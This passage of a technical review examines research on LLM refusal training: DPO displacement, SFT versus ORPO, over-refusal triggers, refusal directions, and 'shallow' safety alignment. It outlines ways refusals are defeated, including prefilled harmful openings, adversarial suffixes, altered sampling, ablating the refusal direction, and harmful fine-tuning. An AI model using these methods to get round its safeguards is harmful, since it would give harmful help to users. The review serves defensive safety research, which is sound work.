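Similarity within each pair may also not be the whole cause. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) measured answers outside the pair being trained on and found that those close in meaning to the preferred answer also became more likely. But when the training set contained many pairs, updates from one pair also affected related answers in others, and the paper suggests that this "semantic spillover" can lower the probability of preferred answers. A filter that scores each pair separately would miss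 this interference. Razin's theory allows for a similar effect, since it shows that extra training examples can make a preferred answer less likely even when their preferences are quite different.

Filtering is also wasteful, because a developer pays for all the pairs and then discards at least 85% of them. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), which still calls displacement a critical issue, tries to use the ambiguous pairs as hints about which way to update the model, without training directly on the gap between the two answers. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps the pairs and changes the optimisation procedure. Both methods are meant for DPO in general, so their success on other preference data wouldn't show that they protect refusal.

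*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), which deals more directly with safety, argues that the usual safety pairs teach refusals that are unnatural for the model, and that these become a shortcut. Its method samples several answers to each prompt, scores them with a reward model and a cost model, and prefers answers that are both informative and clearly harmless. It drops any prompt for which none of the sampled answers is safe. The method addresses unnecessary refusals, which Razin's experiment did not measure. Razin's team counted refusals only on harmful queries, so their filtered model may also have refused more harmless ones.

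### How far the result reaches

Razin and colleagues don't claim that DPO on refusals always makes models refuse less, and they note that developers have used DPO successfully to align models. Their experimental setup made the failure unusually likely. The models were small and already refused most of the prompts, the training set was tiny, and nearly three quarters of the pairs carried no information about whether to refuse. The team also chose the highest learning rate at which the training loss still fell.

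DPO can increase refusal with other data. *MCP Safety Training* (2025) used 4,410 preference pairs to train tool-using models to refuse malicious requests disguised as harmless ones, and most of the models refused more often afterwards. But by the paper's strictest measure, even the best model after DPO, Llama-3.1-8B, failed to refuse two thirds of the test attacks.

The OLMo 3 data would be a good place to look for the same failure in a realistic setting. A large and a small Qwen3 model wrote many of its preference pairs, and on a harmful query both may have refused or both complied, giving a pair of similar responses. Researchers could compute the CHES scores of the safety pairs, remove the pairs with the highest scores and repeat the DPO stage. If the model still refused fewer disguised requests after DPO, similarity between paired responses would be an unlikely cause.

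Razin's results support one part of the symptom critique, the claim that harmful capability remains after safety training. In the run where both answers in every training pair were refusals, the models still began to comply more often. They can't have learned to comply from those examples, so the ability was already there, and a few updates were enough to make the models use it.

The results give less support to critics who think developers need to understand a model's internals before they can trust its training. The CHES score usefully identified harmful training pairs that comparing the texts would have missed. But any developer who measured refusal before and after training would have caught the problem without knowing anything about embeddings.

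The theory explains how this training made refusal less likely, but not why Llama-3-8B-Instruct failed to refuse about a quarter of the harmful queries before the experiment. The CHES score compares the model's embeddings for two answers, and a pair can score high or low whether or not the model recognised that the request was harmful.

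## Three training methods compared on three models

Razin's group tested DPO on two models that already refused most harmful requests. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse, then compared how the trained models behaved and how refusal worked inside each one.

The group trained one copy of each model with ordinary SFT and a second with SFT on answers that begin with GPT-4o's written reasoning about whether the request is harmful. They trained a third copy with ORPO, which teaches the model to imitate a preferred answer and penalises a rejected one.

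The Macquarie University group describes all three starting checkpoints as base models. Qwen3-8B may not be one, because the group also calls it a reasoning model with a thinking mode that can be switched on or off. If it had already had some safety training, that would explain why it started with a much lower attack success rate than the other two on one of the tests.

### Attack success and over-refusal

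The group tested every copy on 2,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak and on 420 requests from StrongREJECT, which mixes plain harmful requests with six kinds of disguise. It measured over-refusal with the 250 harmless requests in XSTest that resemble harmful ones.

| Model | Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
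| Llama | None | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama | SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma | None | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma | SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen | None | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Qwen | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
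| Qwen | SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Ordinary SFT gave the worst results almost everywhere. After it, Llama refused about 60% of the harmless requests and still gave harmful help on 48% of the disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak. Llama had probably learned to react to alarming wording, which harmless requests can contain and disguised harmful ones can avoid. Too much caution would explain the refusals but not the harmful help.

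ORPO had the lowest attack success rate in every comparison, although for Qwen on StrongREJECT its lead over reasoning was small enough to be due to chance. Each model trained with ORPO also refused about a third of the harmless requests.

For Gemma, reasoning training led to almost no refusals of harmless requests, compared with 31.6% over-refusal under ORPO, but it also protected less well against attacks. On StrongREJECT, ORPO blocked every attack and reasoning let 7.9% through, a difference many developers would accept to avoid ORPO's over-refusal. The gap was much larger on WildJailbreak, where the reasoning model gave harmful help 38.6% of the time, against 3.4% for ORPO.

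Llama and Qwen show the same gap between the tests. Adding reasoning to SFT cut the attack success rate against Llama from 34.3% to 6.7% on StrongREJECT, but only from 47.8% to 45.3% on WildJailbreak, where it didn't improve Qwen's result at all. In one example, Llama wrongly wrote in its reasoning that a disguised request for misinformation was merely creative, and then produced the misinformation.

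### Problems with the comparison

Nguyen and colleagues present their study as a comparison in which only the training objective varies. That holds fairly well for the two kinds of SFT, which used the same 20,000 prompts: 16,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset and 4,000 safety prompts from BeaverTails.

ORPO was trained on different data from SFT. It needs a rejected answer for each preferred one, so the researchers matched the 4,000 BeaverTails prompts to the original dataset and obtained a training set of 11,179 prompts. These seem to have included none of the Alpaca instructions. If so, ORPO trained on nearly three times as many safety examples as SFT, with different answers and no ordinary tasks mixed in. Any of these differences could have lowered attack success, even if ORPO's training objective contributed nothing. Running SFT on only the preferred answers from the ORPO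 set would have been a useful control.

The ORPO models may also have become less capable. On 200 four-option questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama scored 35.5% after SFT and 28.5% after ORPO; guessing would score about 25%. The paper gives no score for the starting model, so it's unclear how much training lowered the scores. A model that struggles to write a useful answer will give less harmful help, and an automatic judge will score its answers as safer.

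The attack success column uses Llama Guard 3's labels for answers to harmful requests, while the over-refusal column uses a search for stock refusal phrases. Llama Guard is unsuited to measuring over-refusal because it labels a refusal as safe whether or not the request deserved an answer. On XSTest, it put over-refusal for Gemma at 0.0% after SFT and 0.8% after ORPO, while the phrase search found 36.0% and 31.6%.

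The phrase search misses refusals that use unusual wording. If the refusals in ORPO's training data were worded more variously than those in the SFT data, ORPO's over-refusal would look lower than it was. The group cites earlier work in which three annotators mostly agreed with phrase matching on XSTest, which is some reassurance. The results also vary a little between runs. When the group ran the same Gemma ORPO checkpoint twice under matched conditions, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

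The table is good evidence that reasoning reduced over-refusal relative to ordinary SFT, because those models used the same prompts, but much weaker evidence that preference optimisation itself beats imitation.

### What differed inside the models

The group first calculated a refusal direction for each model using Arditi's method, from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In all three models, the directions after SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after training with reasoning. In Gemma's later layers, the similarity between SFT and ORPO was still between 0.72 and 0.8.

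The next method, activation patching, tests what a part of the network contributes to refusal. Researchers run the model on a harmful prompt, replace the activation at one point with the activation from a harmless prompt, and see how much refusal weakens. Let $L$ be the score of the likeliest refusing token minus that of the likeliest complying token. The effect is

$$\Delta = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}{L_{\text{harmless}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}.$$

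If $L$ is 4 on the harmful prompt, −2 on the harmless one and 1 after patching, then $\Delta = (1-4)/(-2-4) = 0.5$, so the patched part accounts for half the difference between the two prompts. A negative value means that the part was suppressing refusal.

The group patched two kinds of part: attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. In Llama after SFT, the most influential part was an attention head that suppressed refusal, with an effect of −0.33. Its effect was −0.20 after training with reasoning and −0.15 after ORPO. After training with reasoning, one MLP block also had an effect of +0.90. In Qwen, MLP blocks had the largest effects under all three training methods. In Gemma, SFT and ORPO spread refusal evenly over all the parts tested (+0.24 to +0.47), while training with reasoning made the effects uneven.

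Training method and architecture therefore affect how a model computes refusal, but these internal differences correspond poorly to differences in behaviour. Gemma's SFT and ORPO models looked alike under patching and had similar refusal directions, yet their attack success rates on StrongREJECT were 31.0% for SFT and 0.0% for ORPO. This suggests that the measurements miss what makes refusal robust.

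Timing may also explain some of the contrast with reasoning. Gemma and Qwen wrote out their reasoning before every answer, so at the end of the prompt they were about to start reasoning, while the SFT and ORPO models were about to refuse or comply.

Finally, the group steered the models by adding the refusal direction to their activations. It compared layers where the direction was largest relative to the other activity, which it calls recognition layers, with layers where patching had the most effect, which it calls execution layers. These are the results at the greatest strength tested, on 250 WildJailbreak requests:

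| Model | Layers steered | Attack success | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SFT with reasoning | Recognition | 36.0% → 17.2% | 43.0% → 42.5% |
| Gemma, SFT with reasoning | Execution | 38.0% → 32.8% | 41.0% → 40.5% |
| Qwen, SFT | Recognition | 32.8% → 5.6% | 59.0% → 30.0% |
| Qwen, SFT | Execution | 31.2% → 20.4% | 58.5% → 59.0% |

Steering the recognition layers worked better, but it severely damaged Qwen's general ability. Llama was more fragile, and at half that strength its MMLU accuracy fell to 4% or less under every training method. This is far below guessing, so it had mostly stopped giving valid answers. Steering a single attention head didn't usefully improve safety in Llama or Gemma, the two models where the group tried it.

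### The three properties

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no method achieved all three of the properties they wanted:

- refusal that doesn't depend on a few components
- steering towards safety that leaves general ability intact
- behaviour that developers can correct with small, local edits

They call this a trilemma, which suggests that gaining one property means losing another. Tests of three methods on three mid-sized models can't establish that. The group also applies its own criteria loosely. It judges that ORPO lacks the second property because of over-refusal, but that property concerns general ability, and Gemma's ORPO model kept its MMLU accuracy under steering. Its main objection to reasoning is the extra work of generating longer answers, which isn't one of the criteria. It is safer to conclude that every method had a serious drawback in these tests.

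The group also claims that its circuit analysis predicts weaknesses that standard behavioural tests cannot detect, but it found them by running a behavioural test and sorting the results by type of attack. Llama and Gemma after SFT were weakest against requests that reframed the task, for example as role-play, while Qwen was weakest against altered or encoded text. Qwen's ORPO model gave harmful help on 3.8% of StrongREJECT, about 16 requests, and about 11 of those used this kind of text. The overall rate doesn't show this, but a breakdown by type of attack does, without any patching. With 60 requests per type, the group treats these results as preliminary.

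### Why models refuse harmless requests

A harmful training example contains a lot of harmless text. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help making a fake testimonial video. Asking for help and making a video are both harmless, but SFT pairs the whole request with a refusal, and the loss doesn't indicate which words justified it. The model can learn to associate refusal with all of them, including the harmless cues, which the paper calls refusal triggers.

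To test this, GPT-4o rewrote harmful training requests to remove the harm and keep everything else. Before safety training, an "uncensored" version of Llama-3-8B, which rarely refused anything, declined 3.6% of the rewritten requests. It declined all of them after training on refusals alone, and 71.4% after training that also included ordinary instructions. As the rewrites became less like the originals, the refusal rate fell to 45.4%. In a separate test on Llama 2, the harmless requests that the model refused also produced activations closer to those of the triggers than the requests it answered did.

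*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a compatible explanation of how this happens during training. An update on one prompt also changes the model's responses to other prompts, in proportion to how similarly the model represents them. Refusal therefore spreads from harmful prompts to harmless ones that the model represents similarly. After safety training, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B resisted over 90% of attacks but refused more than 20% of prompts that only seemed toxic.

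If the trigger account is right, the remedy is harmless training data that shares the triggers. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 Alpaca instructions with only 248 examples built from the rewritten requests. For the uncensored Llama model, the results were:

| Test | Before training | With Alpaca | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, school maths problems | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
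| Refusals, harmless JailbreakBench requests | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Refusals, hard harmless OR-Bench requests | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| Attack success, SORRY-Bench | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |

The matched examples helped a great deal but made the model somewhat less safe, and it still refused more than half of the difficult harmless requests. The table probably exaggerates the benefit, because the model in the Alpaca column refused nearly every school maths problem, which ordinary safety training doesn't usually cause.

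This account fits the Macquarie results. The harmless examples for Nguyen's SFT models also came from Alpaca, and few of them would resemble a harmful request. These models over-refused the most. Reasoning may have helped because the training text included an explanation of what was wrong with each request, which gave the model more to learn from than the refusal alone. That would explain why Gemma's over-refusal fell from 36.0% to 0.8% on the same prompts, but not why Llama's fell only to 42.8%.

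However, the tendency to refuse indiscriminately is already present before safety training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that the base OLMo 3 model refused safe and unsafe requests alike when its answer began with an apology, including a harmless request about stopping a Python process. The model had already learned in pretraining to follow an apology with a refusal, and safety training has to teach it when to do so.

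### Whether over-refusal has its own geometry

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, argue that over-refusal and correct refusal are different internal processes. If over-refusal were the same process triggered by the wrong request, a developer could only reduce both together. Maskey and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct harmless tasks with alarming content, such as translating a violent sentence or judging its sentiment, and compared the model's activations when it refused with those when it complied.

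The average over-refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the direction for refusing harmful requests. In the middle layers, activations grouped mainly by task, and the wrongly refused translation requests were close to the translation requests the model had answered. It also took more dimensions to describe the variation among over-refusals than among correct refusals. The group infers that there is no single over-refusal direction to remove, and that a correction has to depend on the task.

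| Intervention | Over-refusal | Correct refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 65% |
| Removing the general refusal direction | 25% | 20% |
| Steering by task | 0% | 30% |

Ablating the general direction removed more correct refusals than wrong ones. Steering by task eliminated over-refusal but also removed more than half of the correct refusals, so it did not cleanly separate the two kinds of refusal.

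The evidence is limited in places. All 48 over-refusals in the main dataset came from two tasks, translation and sentiment analysis. A probe could distinguish the two kinds of refusal from the first layer, but Maskey and colleagues acknowledge that it may have picked up differences in wording between the datasets. Their definition of over-refusal is also debatable, because it counts any refusal of a benign task as an error, however harmful the content. A developer might well want a model to refuse to translate dangerous instructions.

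Nguyen steered Gemma's ORPO model away from refusal along a single direction, which cut over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4% while raising attack success only from 3.2% to 4.0%. In Qwen after SFT, steering cut over-refusal by 19.6 points and raised attack success by 8.4 points. Mild steering can apparently remove more wrong refusals than correct ones, at least in some models.

### One refusal direction or several

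Arditi's group showed that removing one direction switches off refusal of harmful requests, but researchers dispute what this implies about how models represent refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 kinds of non-compliance, including refusals on safety grounds, replies that a question lacks information, and statements that the model can't do what the user asks. Each kind had its own direction, and the cosine similarity between any two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6.

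Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. In Gemma-2-9B, each one raised refusal of harmful requests to at least 92% and over-refusal to at least 93%. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal, which might cite safety, the model's lack of a body or confusion about the question.

The directions differed more in their effects when they were removed. Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the models still declined 30% to 50% of the requests they had refused for other reasons. Removing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 kinds had a broader effect, eliminating 69.5% to 87.1% of refusals, depending on the model.

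The paper explains this using sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into many features, only a few of them active at once. Some features were active in all kinds of refusal, and others only in particular kinds. Each direction is a different blend of features that includes the shared ones, so adding any of the directions makes the model refuse. The paper also cites Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found several independent directions that each control refusal and together form a cone.

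Both sides can be right. One direction is often enough to control whether a model refuses harmful requests, but this doesn't show that the model stores refusal as one thing, because a single direction could affect several separate mechanisms.

The number of directions may also depend on how developers word their refusals. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, starts from the fact that many safety datasets begin their refusals with the same few words. If every refusal starts with the same token, the updates from all the examples push the activations in roughly the same direction. Labunets measures this with the stable rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions that carry most of the variation. For the first tokens of the training refusals, it is

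$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{1}{\text{share of the commonest first token}}.$$

If all 80 refusals in a dataset start with "I", the stable rank of the openings is 1. With 16 different openings used five times each, it is 16. In OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, the stable rank of the refusal activations was much lower than 16, at about 1 to 3.

Labunets then trained copies of this model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different openings. Training stopped when a copy refused at least 60% of the time, so the copies refused about equally often. Using more openings spread refusal over more dimensions, and removing a single direction suppressed refusal less.

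The experiment was small, involved one model with a billion parameters, and didn't test an attacker who removes several directions at once. Labunets doesn't think varied wording would be a complete defence. But if wording alone can change the geometry, that weakens Nguyen's claim that the training objective changes it. The ORPO models learned from different answers than the SFT models, and the reasoning models learned from answers that opened with an analysis of the request. Some of the differences inside those models could come from the text they imitated rather than from the training objective.

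## Safety training that mostly changes the first words of an answer

Labunets's experiment changed only how refusals begin. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training may mostly affect how answers begin. On harmful queries, chat models differed from their base models mainly in the first few tokens of the answer. They call this shallow safety alignment.

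### Measuring the difference token by token

Qi's group studied Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, each as a base model and as a chat model. They took 330 harmful instructions from a benchmark called HEx-PHI and paired each with a harmful answer from a version of GPT-3.5 that no longer refused. Both versions of a model then read the same answer. At each position $k$, the researchers measured the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token:

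$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})\, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}.$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. In an invented example, suppose the only choices are to refuse or to comply. If the chat model refuses at the first token with probability 0.98 and the base model with probability 0.20, the divergence is about 1.48. If those probabilities are 0.25 and 0.20 thirty tokens into a harmful answer, the divergence is about 0.007, so the two models' predictions at that token are nearly the same.

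In both families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. In a similar measurement on Llama-3.1-8B, Bach and colleagues found that the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 within 20 tokens.

A falling curve alone is weak evidence, because any two models may agree more as a text goes on and leaves fewer plausible next words. A second experiment is more convincing. Qi's group made the base models, which had no safety training, begin their answers with the first words of a refusal:

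| Opening of the answer | Llama-2-7B base, unsafe | Gemma-7B base, unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The chat versions scored 0% and 2.1% without such help. Like the base OLMo 3 model, the base models had evidently learned in pretraining to continue a refusal once it had begun. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its measured effect by making a few opening words more likely. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96.1% of the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

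### Why a compliant opening is hard to undo

The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is a product:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Here $h_1$ is the first token and $h_{>1}$ is everything after it. If training cuts the first factor from 0.5 to 0.001, the whole answer becomes 500 times less likely, even if the second factor doesn't change. An ordinary safety test would show a large improvement. But if something makes the answer start with $h_1$, the probability of the rest is the second factor, which training has barely changed.

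Llama-2-7B-Chat behaved roughly this way. It almost never gave harmful help on plain requests, but when its answer already contained five tokens of a harmful reply, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens. Several kinds of attack work by making a compliant opening more likely, and even unusual sampling settings can produce one by chance.

Qi and colleagues attribute safety training's concentration on the first words of an answer to the training examples. People who write example refusals for SFT don't write answers that start to help with a harmful request and then stop helping. In RLHF the model is scored on its own answers, so once it reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover.

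### Training on recoveries

The researchers therefore trained the model to refuse even after a harmful answer has begun. They built 256 examples, each with a harmful instruction, the beginning of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. The harmful beginning was empty in half the cases and 1 to 100 tokens long in the rest. The loss covered only the refusal. The resulting text is incoherent because it breaks off mid-answer to refuse, but it puts refusals where ordinary data has none. To keep the model useful, they also included harmless instructions paired with the model's own earlier answers.

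They applied this training to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had already been through Meta's safety training:

| Attack | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Answer begins with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer begins with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised text added to the request, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
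| Changed sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later positions. The harmful answers were the same as before, so their wording can't explain why the divergence had been low.

The model appeared to lose little usefulness. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, a judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. AlpacaEval is a weak test of over-refusal, because few of its instructions resemble harmful requests.

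Any extra safety training might have helped, so the results need to be compared with training on the same number of plain refusals. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) made that comparison on Llama-2-7B-Chat in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They also tested whether the model could recover when 50 tokens of harmful text appeared after a refusal had begun.

| Further training | Attack success, harmful text at the start | Attack success, harmful text after a refusal |
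|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Recoveries from a harmful start | 9.0% | 22.3% |
| Recoveries from harmful text at varied positions | 11.0% | 3.4% |

Training on plain refusals left the model very easy to push into harmful answers, so the improvement came from the recovery examples. Recovery also partly carried over to a new position. The third method, Lyu's own, picks the position where the current model is most likely to continue the harmful answer. Lyu's version of the Qi remedy always used 50 harmful tokens, whereas the original varied the number, so the original might have done somewhat better.

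### Protecting the opening during later fine-tuning

Customers often fine-tune a chat model for their own purposes, and this can remove its refusals. When Qi's group trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful question-answer pairs, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates and to 87.9% after six. The model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens.

If the change at those tokens causes the loss of refusal, preventing it should preserve refusal. The group tested this with a loss that limits how far each position can move. Let $\Delta_t$ be the change in the log-probability of the training answer's token $t$ since fine-tuning began. The new loss multiplies that token's usual gradient by

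$$w_t = 2\,\sigma(-\beta_t\, \Delta_t).$$

The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely. The researchers set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. Once a token has become about 20 times as likely ($\Delta_t = 3$), its weight is about 0.005 if $\beta_t = 2$ but still 0.85 if $\beta_t = 0.1$. Fine-tuning therefore soon stops changing the opening but can still adapt the rest of the answer to the task.

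These results are for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The task score measures overlap with a reference answer for summaries and database queries, and accuracy for maths.

| Fine-tuning data | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, constrained | Task score, ordinary | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
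| School maths | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

This is good causal evidence that, in these models, fine-tuning removes refusal largely by changing the opening. The constraint did little harm to performance except on maths, and Gemma's maths performance did not drop. But the constraint only helps when the developer runs the fine-tuning, as with a paid service, because someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out. It also preserves a shallow refusal without making it deeper.

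### Does the training signal fade?

Bach's group proposes a deeper cause, which they call incomplete learning. They argue that the gradient is strong for early tokens and weakens along the answer, so training never finishes changing the model's preferences for later tokens. They give two reasons for this difference. Later predictions depend on a longer context, which they think dilutes the signal. Early tokens also influence everything after them, so the weights that matter for early positions receive updates from many terms of the loss.

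Neither reason is convincing as it stands. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so it has no separate weights for early positions. Pretraining uses the same token-by-token loss, and models still learn to predict late tokens well. Qi's recovery examples also used this loss and changed the model's behaviour deep into an answer.

The paper defines a gradient measure for each position that would test the idea directly, but its evidence comes from finished models. Besides the divergence curve, it counts "base-favored tokens", which the base model gives a higher probability than the chat model does. Harmful contexts had about 45 of these tokens in the first positions and 35 later, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Bach and colleagues interpret these tokens as signs of unfinished training.

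The count doesn't support that interpretation. Probabilities add up to one, so whenever the two models differ, the base model must give some tokens a higher probability than the chat model does. If safety training succeeds in making "Sure" less likely, "Sure" becomes a base-favored token. The count was also highest at the start of the answer, where training had supposedly had the most effect, and the paper needs a separate explanation for this, that the old preferences compete with the new. Most of the base-favored tokens were punctuation and formatting. The two models came from different Llama releases (3.1 for the base model and 3 for the chat model), which could account for some of the differences. After the researchers applied their own remedy, the model was safer, but base-favored tokens became more frequent.

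Their intervention is better evidence, but it supports a weaker claim. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote its answer, they lowered the score of each token the base model favored, in proportion to the base model's preference for it. When the answer began with four tokens of harmful text, attack success fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. This shows that moving the model further from its base model suppresses harmful continuations. The same result would be expected whatever had kept the two models close, so the fading gradient remains a hypothesis about the cause.

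Running two models at once is expensive, so the group also trained the effect into the weights. The student model learns to imitate a "teacher" whose token scores are

$$1.2 \times \text{chat} - 0.2 \times \text{base},$$

which exaggerates whatever safety training changed. A further penalty shrinks the scores of the 100 most base-favored tokens in harmful contexts. With a longer harmful beginning, the results were:

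| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

The gains are large, though Qwen2.5 still failed almost half the time. General knowledge scores moved by less than one point. On Llama-2, Qi's simpler recovery examples did about as well (0.8%), so the results don't favour the more elaborate diagnosis.

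Lyu and colleagues offer a simpler explanation: the model has little to learn from the later tokens of a refusal. In SFT, the push on the correct token's score is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. An opening "I" with $p = 0.05$ gets a push of 0.95, while a later word with $p = 0.95$ gets 0.05. Since base models can already continue a refusal, most of the learning happens at the start. They proved that training stays shallow if the base model is nearly certain of every later token and the updates are small enough.

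Real models are less certain than the proof assumes. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off around 0.5, which leaves about half the maximum training signal. The explanation therefore accounts for a signal that weakens later in the answer, but not for one that nearly disappears. It does predict that recovery examples should work, because a refusal is very unlikely after a harmful beginning and so produces a large update.

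DPO needs a slightly different explanation, because its rejected answers often contain harmful text from start to finish. But its loss depends only on each answer's total log-probability, so a large drop in the log-probability of the opening tokens can be enough to make the loss small. With $\beta = 0.1$, a drop of 40 gives a margin of 4 and cuts the gradient weight to about 0.02, after which the later tokens receive little further training.

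The training schedule matters too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that trains in stages, and measured how strongly each suppressed the tokens of 200 rejected answers. Across three models, average suppression between positions 20 and 100 was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. If fading were built into token-by-token training, as Bach's group argues, a change of schedule shouldn't have made that much difference.

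### Training on reasoned refusals

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) use "shallow" in another sense in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*. They argue that disguised requests get through because models refuse by matching surface patterns, without working out why a request is harmful.

To test this, they looked for attention heads involved in reasoning. They trained a probe on each head to tell correct from incorrect answers to common-sense questions, and took the most accurate tenth of the heads in the first 11 layers. Then they switched those heads off:

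| Model | Common-sense accuracy | Safe answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.4% → 23.8% | 100% → 99.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 48.7% → 33.4% | 99.6% → 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.3% → 32.8% | 97.0% → 98.2% |

Reasoning got much worse but refusal didn't, and Hu's group takes this as proof that refusal doesn't depend on reasoning. That seems likely for undisguised harmful prompts. Their probes could separate such prompts from ordinary factual questions almost perfectly from the earliest layers, so there was little to reason about. But they need to show this for disguised requests, which the test didn't include.

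The choice of heads is also questionable. The reasoning probes in those 11 layers performed close to chance, so the "most accurate" heads may have ranked highest by luck. Switching off the same number of random heads might reduce common-sense accuracy just as much. As with Nguyen's ORPO models, a loss of ability could also be mistaken for an improvement in safety.

The training that followed was more successful. The models learned to write GPT-4o's reasoning before the answer, as in Nguyen's study and much as in deliberative alignment. In about 15% of the remaining failures, sound reasoning led to an unsafe answer or faulty reasoning led to a safe one. Ordinary DPO gives the whole response a single preference, so it can't distinguish a fault in the reasoning from a fault in the answer.

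Alignment-Weighted DPO (AW-DPO) scores the two parts separately. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and a judge rates the harmfulness of the reasoning, the answer and the whole. Let $d_r$ and $d_a$ be the differences in harmfulness between the rejected and the preferred response, for the reasoning and the answer. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{d_r}{d_r + d_a}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reasoning}} + \frac{d_a}{d_r + d_a}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}},$$

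where each $\mathcal{L}$ on the right is a DPO loss over that part alone. If the rejected reasoning is worse by 1 point and the rejected answer by 4, the answer gets 80% of the weight.

The table shows average attack success on SORRY-Bench, over plain requests and 20 kinds of disguise:

| Base model | No training | SFT on refusals | SFT with reasoning | SFT on refusals, then DPO | SFT with reasoning, then AW-DPO |
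|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.3% | 26.0% | 7.6% | 9.1% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.7% | 11.3% | 7.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.0% | 9.2% | 5.4% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 41.4% | 30.2% | 6.6% | 3.8% | 0.9% |

Adding reasoning to the SFT examples helped every model, most of all the two that had learned least from plain refusals. But the benefit may depend on the test, since reasoning helped Nguyen's models much less on WildJailbreak.

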